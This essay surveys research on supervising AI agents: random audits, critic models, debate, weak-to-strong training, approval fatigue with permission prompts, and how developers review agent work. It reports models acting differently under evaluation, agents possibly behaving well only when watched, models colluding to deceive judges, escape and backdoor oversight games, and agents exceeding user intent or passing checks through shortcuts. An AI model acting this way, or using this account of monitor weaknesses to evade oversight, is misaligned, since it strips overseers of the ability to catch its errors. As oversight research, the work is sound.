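In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) would mostly use deterrence on people rather than on the model. Their co-author Milind Tambe also helped build ARMOR, and they propose similar games to catch, for example, a paid rater who deliberately corrupts the judgments used to train a model. Deterrence makes more sense for a rater than for the model because a rater can lose a job. It can also work on companies. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a company obeys the rules if complying costs less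 than the chance of detection times the fine and other losses.

Even human violators may not believe they will be inspected. The games usually assume that the attacker knows the odds of inspection. Kim and colleagues concede that full knowledge is unrealistic but defend the assumption as cautious, because a schedule that holds up against an attacker who knows the odds should also hold up against one who doesn't. This is a good argument about protection, but it doesn't extend to deterrence, because an audit can't deter someone who has never heard of it.

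AI researchers have most directly questioned the assumption that the violator can't tell when an inspection is coming. Kim and colleagues cite research in which models behaved differently during evaluation. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits because agents may learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. But random timing doesn't help if the agent can tell a test from real work.

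A better method is to let the agent do real work and choose what to audit afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues describe a protocol for this but don't test it. The random draw happens after the answer is fixed, and neither the solver nor the auditor sees the result. Since nobody has decided what to audit when the agent acts, it can't limit its harmful actions to the ones that will go unchecked. This works for code that waits a day before release, but it can't undo an email that has already gone out.

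### Random audits as a measure of errors

A random audit is useful even if it deters nobody, because randomly chosen cases tend to resemble the rest. Suppose an agent produces 10,000 pieces of work and people review 500 at random. If they find defects in 15, they can estimate that about 3% of the work has a defect they would recognise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.7% to 4.9%. This estimate is valid whatever the agent's motives, provided that the agent can't tell which pieces they will pick.

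The estimated defect rate depends heavily on the reviewers' hit rate. If they recognise only half of the defects, the true rate is nearer 6%. Perfect reviewers who found no defects in the 500 could be fairly confident that the defect rate is below 0.6%, but if reviewers recognise only 5% of defects, the same result is compatible with a defect rate of 12%. Planting known defects, as in the covert tests of guards, makes it possible to estimate the hit rate and correct for it, at least for the kinds of defect that somebody thought to plant.

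Most organisations also have a quick first check that picks out suspicious work for closer review, so the work it picks is not a random sample. In Agarwal and colleagues' protocol, a judge, who may be a person, reviews everything the first check flags and a random share of the rest. Each unflagged case the judge reviews then represents others like it that the judge did not see.

Suppose the first check flags 500 of 10,000 answers, and the judge finds that 200 of those are wrong. The judge also reviews a random 5% of the 9,500 unflagged answers, which is 475, and finds 5 wrong. Because the sample covers 1 in 20 unflagged answers, the estimate is 100 wrong answers among the unflagged and 300 in all, or 3%. Dividing the 205 errors found by the 975 answers reviewed would overstate the error rate at 21%. The audit also gives an estimate of the first check's hit rate, which is 200 of about 300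 errors.

Such estimates are rough when errors are rare. Finding 5 unflagged errors is consistent with a true total of anywhere from about 30 to 230. In the earlier example of 10 harmful actions among 10,000, a random fifth of the actions would contain only two harmful ones on average. A company would need a far larger sample to tell whether 5, 10 or 20 harmful actions had occurred, and it may care more about finding each one than about knowing the rate.

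Agarwal and colleagues also warn that the method estimates what the judge would have said about all the work, which may differ from the truth. The estimate leaves out any error that the judge would never recognise, however many answers the judge reviews.

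## The case for giving supervisors machine help

A supervisor who would never find an error alone may recognise it at once when someone points to the right line, and an AI model could do the pointing. Supporters of machine help think this would let people judge systems that are too capable for them to supervise unaided. They call for machine reviewers, which are AI models that check another system's actions or output, either to help a person do the checking or to do it in the person's place.

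### When checking is easier than producing

Giving supervisors machine help depends on checking an answer being easier than producing it, which is sometimes true. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051. Anyone with a calculator can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 works, without trusting whoever found the answer or knowing how they did it.

To check that a summary of a 300-page contract leaves out nothing important, a supervisor has to read the contract, which is most of the work of writing the summary. Other work takes as much skill to check as to produce. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted mathematical proof, which the person giving feedback may not be competent to judge.

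A machine helper can sometimes turn a hard check into an easy one. If it reports that a contract summary omits a penalty clause on page 212, the supervisor can confirm or reject that in a minute. But if it reports that nothing is missing, the supervisor must either read the contract or trust the helper. Machine help is therefore better at showing that work has a flaw than at showing that it has none.

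### Written critiques

The simplest kind of helper reads a question and an answer, quotes the parts of the answer that look wrong and explains why. A person then decides which of the complaints are right. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how OpenAI trained such a critic, called CriticGPT:

1. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs and recorded what each bug was.
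2. The critic wrote several critiques of each altered answer, and the contractors rated them.
3. OpenAI used the ratings to train the critic, just as developers train other models on human approval.

Such training can teach a model to write convincing errors. The inserted bugs partly guarded against this, because a contractor who knew where the bug was could tell whether a critique had found it.

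On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught more inserted bugs than the reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each answer.

The critic also reported more bugs that did not exist. When people started from its draft, they found about as many real problems (hits, in signal detection terms) as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones (false alarms). They often kept or deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own, so most of the hits came from the critic.

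In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a second person looked at the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without critiques, second reviewers marked down 6% of "flawless" answers. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only the answers CriticGPT flagged. If it flagged a quarter of all the answers, second reviewers would have confirmed problems in 6% of the total, the same share as without critiques, but they would have needed to read only that quarter.

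CriticGPT, now mainly of historical interest, reviewed short pieces of code in a single file. An agent may change dozens of files, but McAleese and colleagues did not test CriticGPT on bugs spread across many parts of a program.

### Debate before a weaker judge

A critique can be wrong in ways its reader can't detect. Debate is meant to address this by giving a second model a reason to expose the first one's errors. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a model read the story and defended different answers, only one of which was correct. They wrote arguments for three rounds, and each could see the other's arguments from earlier rounds. A judge who had not read the story then chose an answer. Software marked every quotation that matched the text exactly,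 so the judge could tell which ones were real.

For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time, and others got no help at all.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Guessing would score 50%. In earlier research, people who had the story in front of them scored 89% on similar questions, so debate made up for most of the accuracy the human judges lost by not having the story. Judges in debates without live questioning also had a fair sense of when they were right. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right.

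Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by having them write many arguments and keeping those that another model rated most convincing. This made an AI judge less accurate when it heard from a single adviser, much as training on approval misled the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment. But it made the judge more accurate in debates, because the debaters improved more at defending correct answers than wrong ones. This is the most encouraging result in the study, though selecting the best of several arguments is a milder test than training a model to win.

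The judges lacked only access to the story, and could easily understand quotations from it. In a debate about Christiano's particle accelerator, both sides might quote genuine equations that the judge couldn't follow. The judges also knew that one of the two answers was right, whereas a supervisor reviewing an agent's work may be given two wrong explanations.

### Training a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels

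Developers can also train a strong model on a supervisor's flawed judgments, hoping it will learn what the supervisor meant and ignore the mistakes. If this works, the model could become a better reviewer than the supervisor.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, then trained a large model on those labels. To see how well the large model could have done, they trained another copy of it on correct answers. They measured success as

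share of gap recovered = (large model taught by small model − small model) / (large model taught correct answers − small model).

Suppose the small model scores 60%, and the large one scores 90% when trained on correct answers and 75% when trained on the small model's answers. The large model has then recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%.

On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 model taught by a model of roughly GPT-2's ability typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two. Rewarding the large model for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted its teacher, raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and the largest student.

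The method did much worse at predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, where the large model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This task is the closest in the study to supervision, because developers use such predictions to train their models.

A student can do better than its teacher because it already knows much about the task, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. A few scattered errors in the labels won't prevent this. But if the teacher consistently rates confident answers above correct ones, the student may learn to do the same. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the teacher was much weaker than the student. The student's accuracy rose early in training, then fell as it learned the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It attributes the main limits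 to the teacher's quality and the training objective, and warns against training too long on weak labels.

Another reason for caution is that the large models had already been trained on a lot of text by people who could do these tasks. Knowledge that no one has written down may be harder to draw out.

### Dividing the work between people and machines

More recent experiments with newer models have tested ways to divide the work between people and AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people and an AI model judge whether 1,918 sentences from AI answers were accurate. The model searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its most common verdict was taken as its answer, and the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence. People judged the 280 sentences for which the model's confidence was 62% or lower.

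| Who judged | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the evidence the AI found | 91.3% |

People were worse than the AI overall but better on the sentences that were hard for the AI (71.3% against 60.5%). The researchers chose the 62% cutoff after seeing which cutoffs worked best, so the gain may be slightly overstated. The best combination still got about 167 sentences wrong. By the study's figures, the AI was confident about roughly 125 of those, and no person checked them.

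The kind of AI help people received made a large difference. Quotations from websites helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they tended to accept the verdict even when it was wrong. A one-round debate, in which they saw opposing AI arguments, did not help. In a later round of testing, when people had more practice, the quotations stopped helping, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than giving them no AI help.

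Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried this approach on a wider range of problems, with much less success. They collected 3,957 items, such as factual questions, transcripts in which a model might be lying, and plans by agents that might be unsafe. They chose sets of problems that were hard for AI models, to leave room for improvement. Groups of three people got 62.5% right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got 65.3%. The groups and Claude often erred on different items, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have got 78.0%.

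The researchers found no reliable way to choose between the human's answer and the AI's. They tried 260 combinations of data and selection methods. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points worse than always using whichever source was more accurate overall. The method in Jain and colleagues' study worked because the AI's confidence was lower on the sentences where people did better. In the newer study, the models' stated confidence was a poorer guide, scoring 0.73 and 0.68 at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

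Shi and colleagues also gave some people help from an AI model. One form offered three possible answers with reasons, and the other split the problem into parts and filled in those where the model had high confidence. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% and 64.5% respectively. But on items the model got wrong, where a supervisor is most useful, people's accuracy fell from about 37% to 21% with the first form and from 36% to 22% with the second.

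The same thing happened with unsafe agent plans. People working alone recognised 89.7% of one set of detailed unsafe plans, but only 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help. They also became better at recognising safe plans, so the help may have made them less willing to flag plans without making them worse at telling safe from unsafe. People were not randomly assigned to the groups, so something other than the help could explain part of the difference. Still, a company that gives its reviewers an assistant should measure how often they catch the assistant's errors, because that rate can fall while their overall score stays stable.

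### Who checks the helper?

The main objection to machine help is that the helper needs supervision too. A person who can't judge an agent's work may not be able to judge a review of it either. Adding another model to review the reviewer leaves the same problem, because a person still has to judge the last model's review.

Supporters can reply that an AI reviewer is easier to test than an AI agent. A company can run the reviewer overnight on thousands of pieces of work with planted errors, and few human supervisors face a test that large. But as with the covert tests of guards, the test measures only how well the reviewer catches the kinds of errors that somebody thought to plant.

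Another reply is to build a chain, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Engels calculated how often such chains would succeed. Every step has to work, so the chances multiply. If three steps each succeed 90% of the time, all three succeed only 73% of the time. A smaller gap between models makes each step more likely to succeed, but the chain then needs more steps.

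For a system 400 Elo points more capable than the first supervisor, the estimated chance that oversight would succeed was 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden killer), 10.0% in a search for backdoors in code, and 9.4% in a role-played attempt by an AI to escape. These figures are not forecasts, because the supervised models were instructed to get past their supervisors, and in the escape game another AI model decided who had won. But they don't support the hope that a chain of supervisors will be reliable just because each one is only a little weaker than the next.

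Debate assumes that the two models really oppose each other, but Engels notes that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### What elaborate work records do to machine reviewers

An agent often submits an account of its work with the result, listing what it looked up and verified. A thorough-looking account could lead a reviewer to miss an error. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used signal detection theory to test whether this happens when the reviewer is an AI model.

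In one experiment, five models judged restaurant recommendations for 19 requests, such as a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. Half the recommendations were correct and half broke one requirement. The models always saw a customer review that exposed the error. Only two things varied. One was the record of the work, which ranged from nothing to a long account with a claim that the requirement broken by the bad recommendation had been double-checked. The other was whether labels showed which restaurant each customer review described.

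The table gives the average results for all five models when the reviews had no labels.

| Record shown | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed account | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed account with false check | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

As the records grew longer, the models rejected more and more good recommendations. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones, barely changed, but their criterion moved steadily towards rejection. The size of the effect varied greatly between models. Without labels, the false alarm rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next rose from 58% with no record to 96% with the longest, while the rates of two Claude Opus models rose by only 8 and 11 percentage points.

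Missing labels caused much of the problem, since some suspicion is reasonable when the record doesn't show which restaurant a complaint is about. Adding labels cut the odds of a false alarm by about two thirds. Even with labels, though, three of the five models rejected more good recommendations as the record grew, with Qwen3-Next's rate rising from 25% to 65%. Its confidence didn't help identify these errors, because it averaged about 94 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 95 when it rightly accepted one.

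The evidence that sensitivity didn't fall is weaker than the evidence that the criterion moved. The models caught nearly every error because the proof was in front of them, and d′ is hard to estimate with so few misses. The test doesn't show whether a polished record would hide an error that takes work to find. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing buried errors next.

A reviewer with a 60% false alarm rate would be useless for watching an agent whose harmful actions are rare. If that rate held in the earlier example of 10 harmful actions among 10,000, the reviewer would flag about 6,000 harmless ones. A company could reduce false alarms by labelling evidence clearly and showing the reviewer the work without the agent's account of it.

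### Shared errors and written reasoning

A second reviewer adds little if it misses the same things as the first. Shi and colleagues measured how closely two reviewers' errors matched, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always coinciding). They found 0.60 for Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini, but 0.41 for a person and a model.

In the earlier example, two reviewers each missed 20% of threats, but only 4% got past both because their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.41, about 11% would get past both, and at 0.60 about 14% would. So a human reviewer adds more to a model than a second, equally accurate model does, but much less than an independent reviewer would.

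This is one comparison between two models, and some of the overlap probably comes from items that are hard for everyone. But Claude and Gemini come from different companies, and a model reviewing the work of its own copy might well share more of its errors. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that AI judges also tend to favour their own outputs. The person's advantage can also shrink, because people who had AI help in Shi and colleagues' study began to make more of the model's mistakes. This supports Mitchell and colleagues' advice that supervisors write down their own view first.

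A machine reviewer may also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This reasoning can reveal a plan that no single command would show. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. A company that relies on such reasoning therefore also needs independent evidence of what the model did.

### Numbers, attention and skill

Machine help is most useful when there are too few people to review every action. The supervisor in the earlier example could review only a random fifth of 10,000 actions and caught 1.6 of the 10 harmful ones on average. If a machine reviewer with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.05 checks every action first, it passes about 509 to the supervisor, of which 9 are harmful. If the supervisor is as accurate on these as on any others, they catch 7.2 on average while reading about a quarter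 as many actions as before. Only a random audit of the unflagged actions could find the harmful one that the machine missed.

This arrangement may also help with attention. Harmful actions now make up 1.8% of what the supervisor sees, up from 0.1%, and people miss fewer threats when threats are less rare. In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI was wrong on 12% of all sentences but 40% of those it passed to people. A machine's performance also doesn't decline from boredom late in a shift. But a person who sees the machine's verdict first may stop looking, so it is safer to show people the evidence without the verdict.

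Machine help has a more limited effect on skill. McAleese and colleagues thought their human reviewers missed bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular software libraries. A machine critic can make up for both if the reviewer can see what is wrong once it points to a line. If the reviewer still can't understand the flaw, their approval adds nothing, and the company is relying on the machine's hit rate alone.

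## Do supervisors miss problems through inattention or lack of knowledge?

A machine reviewer that points to the right line can help a supervisor who doesn't understand a command. But a supervisor who has stopped reading needs fewer requests, sent when the supervisor is likely to pay attention.

The hit rate doesn't show which problem an employer has, because it combines them:

hit rate = share of threats the supervisor properly examines × share of those they recognise

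The earlier supervisor with a hit rate of 0.40 examined half of the threats and recognised 80% of those, but someone who examined 80% and recognised half of those would have the same hit rate. The formula leaves out lucky guesses. To tell the two supervisors apart, we need evidence of what they did before approving something, or a test of what they know.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* provides some of that evidence for finished code. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two of the tasks. In two others, its code had a silent defect, which is an error that the routine checks don't reveal. In the remaining two, its code failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. People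 could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

One task was to total members' charges, and the defective version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance that wasn't zero, but rerunning the example supplied with the task would not have revealed the defect.

People fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. Self-rated beginners in Python fixed it in 2 of 12 tasks (16.7%), intermediate programmers in 39.1%, and advanced programmers in 8 of 14 (57.1%). We would expect this pattern if knowledge matters, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so using agents a lot may teach people little about checking the agents' work.

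The researchers also traced what people did before submitting the code, which shows how the other 43 defects got through. The causes in the last column are inferences from their counts.

| What happened | Defects | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| No check beyond the compulsory one | 6 | Too little effort |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 | Unclear |
| A test of a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 | Not knowing what could go wrong |
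| A test that exposed the defect, which the person did not recognise | 5 | Lack of knowledge, or a careless glance |
| The person recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 | Probably lack of skill |

Of the 43 misses, 14 look more like a lack of knowledge than a lack of effort, and only 6 clearly look more like a lack of effort. The 23 in the second row could be either. A person who just asks the agent to "check" the code may be avoiding effort or may not know what else to check.

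The differences between tasks also suggest that knowledge matters. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 fixed a defect in a program meant to merge overlapping class times, where one extra character made it merge back-to-back classes too. People spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the class-times task, compared with 6.1 on the refund task. The class-times task may simply have been longer, but haste is an unlikely explanation for such a low success rate.

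Other results from the study suggest that people missed defects through inattention. They fixed nearly twice the share of defects in the second round, after seeing how their first three solutions did. They were no more likely to make an extra check (92% of tasks in the first round, 91% in the second), but they recognised the defect more often. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". People may also have learned what kind of defect the study contained. Either way, their expectations changed more than their skill, since nobody gets much better at Python in an hour. The prevalence effect suggests that an employer would struggle to keep supervisors this suspicious where serious errors are rare.

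Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On a five-point scale, they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points more thorough for the task where they fixed the defect. Their general skill was the same both times, so a difference in effort may explain why they fixed only one. But they gave the ratings after finishing each task, and finding a defect would make most people feel they had been thorough.

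A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. If this is right, the best time to ask for a careful review is just after a visible failure. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but they call the finding only suggestive.

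People were poor judges of whether they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An employer therefore can't count on supervisors to ask for help when they need it. Sensors may not solve this either, because eye-tracking and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish the defects people caught from those they missed.

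### Approving one command after another

Reviewing a finished program takes minutes, while approving a command takes seconds and may come up hundreds of times a day. Approval fatigue should therefore matter more for commands, and Anthropic has published a large study of them. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in a test environment and knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it did nothing.)

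Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the automatic check in Claude Code, blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only 6 commands that auto mode allowed.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They can't have forgotten that much about computers in one session. If they recognised a constant share of the dangerous commands they examined, the share they examined must have fallen by about 70%.

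This is good evidence of approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command's place in the session was random. If it came late mainly for people who clicked through prompts quickly, part of the fall is due to differences between people rather than fatigue.

Fatigue also doesn't explain most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They may already have had a habit of clicking "approve", or not cared what happened to a test environment that held none of their work. They may also not have understood the commands. Anthropic calls the commands clearly dangerous, but doesn't report testing whether the testers could recognise the danger when asked.

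The data from real use are no clearer, since the 97% approval rate could simply mean that the commands were safe. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they do engage with some requests, although they may reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way.

Supervision doesn't cover some actions because many users have chosen not to be asked about them. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

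Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, didn't report how often the testers or the check refused harmless commands in the study. In an earlier Anthropic evaluation, the check blocked only 0.4% of harmless commands from employees' real work, but it also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The company said then that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. The software developer Simon Willison made a similar point about the newer figures, noting that a check that blocks 89% of harmful actions still lets 11% through.

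Outside tests have found worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a higher miss rate than the company had reported. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested auto mode on two sets of tasks. On the first, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% with no approval system. On the second, 62.7% ended in harm. The paper proposes a competing check, so its results warrant some caution, and neither figure shows that people would have done better. Still, the results suggest that the 89% depends heavily on the danger being visible in the command.

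### Commands that hide what they do

*Shall We Approve?* attributes the failures of checks that read only text to poor visibility rather than leniency. It pairs each dangerous task with a safe twin, in which the corresponding command does no harm. Without a report of what a command would do, the paper's own check blocked 61.8% of the commands in the safe twins. With the report, it blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and only 1.0% of those in the safe twins. The report improved the check's ability to tell harmful commands from safe ones, which a stricter criterion could not have done.

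People face the same difficulty when a prompt shows only a script's name, such as "python3 setup.py", an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). Lack of information is therefore a third cause of misses, and neither rest nor training will fix it. It also seems common, since most approval prompts in real products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

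Still, lack of knowledge may cause less harm than not looking at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for permission. In 31, the permission prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. Some reports fall into both groups. The reports are probably not a representative sample, but the gap is large.

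Inattention may also result from a lack of information. Someone who faces hundreds of prompts and learns little from any of them has a good reason to stop reading them or switch them off. In that case, more informative prompts could improve both attention and knowledge.

### How developers and scientists check agents

Experiments with planted errors can't show how people check agents when nobody is testing them. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Most said they never actively watched an agent's reasoning while it worked. They focused on setting limits and agreeing on a plan beforehand, then reviewed the result.

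To save time in that review, they relied on the agent's plan and on passing tests, and skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. They also trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Treating the plan as proof of what the agent did is risky because an agent writes its plan before it meets any obstacles. A sensible plan to back up a database and then change it doesn't show that the agent made the backup or that the backup worked. A developer can read the plan carefully and still not know what happened. One developer in the study said he looked at the plan and the result and didn't care what the agent did in between.

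When supervisors trust work in an area they don't know, they miss problems through lack of knowledge. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month before. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he said, but he admitted that he wasn't able to judge Go code. Asking him to pay more attention would not have helped.

The other shortcuts are mostly deliberate ways to save effort. The developers knew they were skimming, and some checked much more carefully when the code mattered. One read and approved every line of serious software, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. This fits Moray and Inagaki's argument that it is sensible for people to look less often at things that seldom fail. Skimming becomes a mistake when the developer misjudges the stakes or how often the agent departs from its plan.

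The interviews show that these habits exist but not how often they cause developers to miss errors. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the developers gave their agents fairly small tasks. People who supervise the longer tasks of 2026 may watch more closely, or they may have stopped reading the code.

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, report from a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do routine research tasks. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate each fly's average speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut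 only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its result.

The scientists missed the error at first because the number they checked couldn't reveal it. They were looking for faults and knew the correct method, so neither inattention nor ignorance explains the miss. On another set of flies, the same shortcut might have given a badly wrong answer.

In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher used a simple graph as a first check, because the left and right legs of a walking fly should move in turn. This is an efficient use of expertise, since one look at the graph can reveal that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't catch every error. For example, Python counts from zero and MATLAB, another programming language, counts from one. An agent that carelessly moves data between them can shift every label by one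 video frame without making the graph look wrong.

Passi and Singh conclude that a person can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the agent, can see what it is doing and have enough control over it. They argue that companies tend to provide stop buttons and approval prompts but neglect the first two conditions. Recording everything the agents do doesn't meet those conditions. In one example, five agents exchanged 90 messages to identify the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The log came to 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading. Samir Passi also co-wrote the interview study and Mitchell and colleagues' paper on oversight, so agreement among the three papers is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

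### Better records and false confidence

A better summary might help if a full log is too long and a plan provides too little evidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested several summaries with a web-browsing agent in three studies of 12 people each.

In the first study, people used the agent's ordinary log. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. One person saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. That person noticed and understood the problem but chose not to act on it, so neither inattention nor lack of knowledge explains the failure.

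The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the ranking is tentative. Judging by people's explanations, the flowchart may have done badly because several of them accepted a wrong answer when the steps seemed reasonable. The developers had similarly accepted code because the plan seemed reasonable.

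For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full log and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. They compared this with the ordinary log, using a set of outputs of which half were right and half were wrong. Participants knew their job was to judge the answer and had about five minutes for each.

| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
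| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display's small gain in accuracy came entirely from people rejecting two fewer correct answers. It saved time, but it didn't help people catch more wrong answers, and it made them more confident when they were wrong. Its green ticks may be partly to blame, because they appeared even when the agent's log wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

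The people in this study were checking one answer at a time and had been told to look for mistakes, so approval fatigue can't explain why they missed nearly half of the wrong answers. Some had checked the arithmetic carefully and overlooked an error elsewhere, which suggests that they paid attention but didn't know where to direct it. With so few people, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in the hit rate.

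### How much each cause explains

For permission prompts, inattention probably causes more misses than lack of knowledge. The share of problems that testers caught fell by more than two thirds within a session, many users have switched prompts off, and in most of the file-damage reports that involved user review, the user had let the agent act without asking. But we don't know how many of the testers' early misses were due to lack of knowledge, and it could be a large share.

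For finished work, lack of knowledge and information probably matters more than inattention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people made at least one extra check in 65 of 71 tasks with a silent defect, but often none that could have revealed the defect. The missing knowledge was often specific. A programmer who knows Python well may still not think to test a refund. General training would do little for that programmer, who might need only a list of the requirements the routine checks haven't tested.

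Lack of knowledge is likely to account for a larger share of missed problems as companies automate approvals. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November 2026 auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan. If users see fewer approval prompts, they are less likely to tire of them, and more of their supervision will consist of judging finished work.

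A better experiment on permission prompts could separate inattention from lack of knowledge. Like Anthropic's, it would put one dangerous command among ordinary prompts, but it would randomize whether the command came after 5 or 60 other prompts and whether it came with a plain-language explanation of what it would do. Afterwards, each tester would see the command again among similar-looking harmless ones and say which were dangerous and why.

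The number of earlier prompts would show the effect of fatigue, and the plain explanation would show the effect of better information. The questions at the end would measure how many of the dangerous commands testers can recognise. If they recognised 80% when asked, a hit rate of 13.6% during the session would mean that they had properly examined about 17% of the dangerous commands. If they recognised 20%, they would have examined about 68%, and ignorance would be the main problem. People are more suspicious when asked directly, so this method would somewhat overstate what testers know and understate how many commands they examined.

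With about 105 people in each of four groups, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 17% versus 5%. The total of about 420 people is well under half the number in Anthropic's study.

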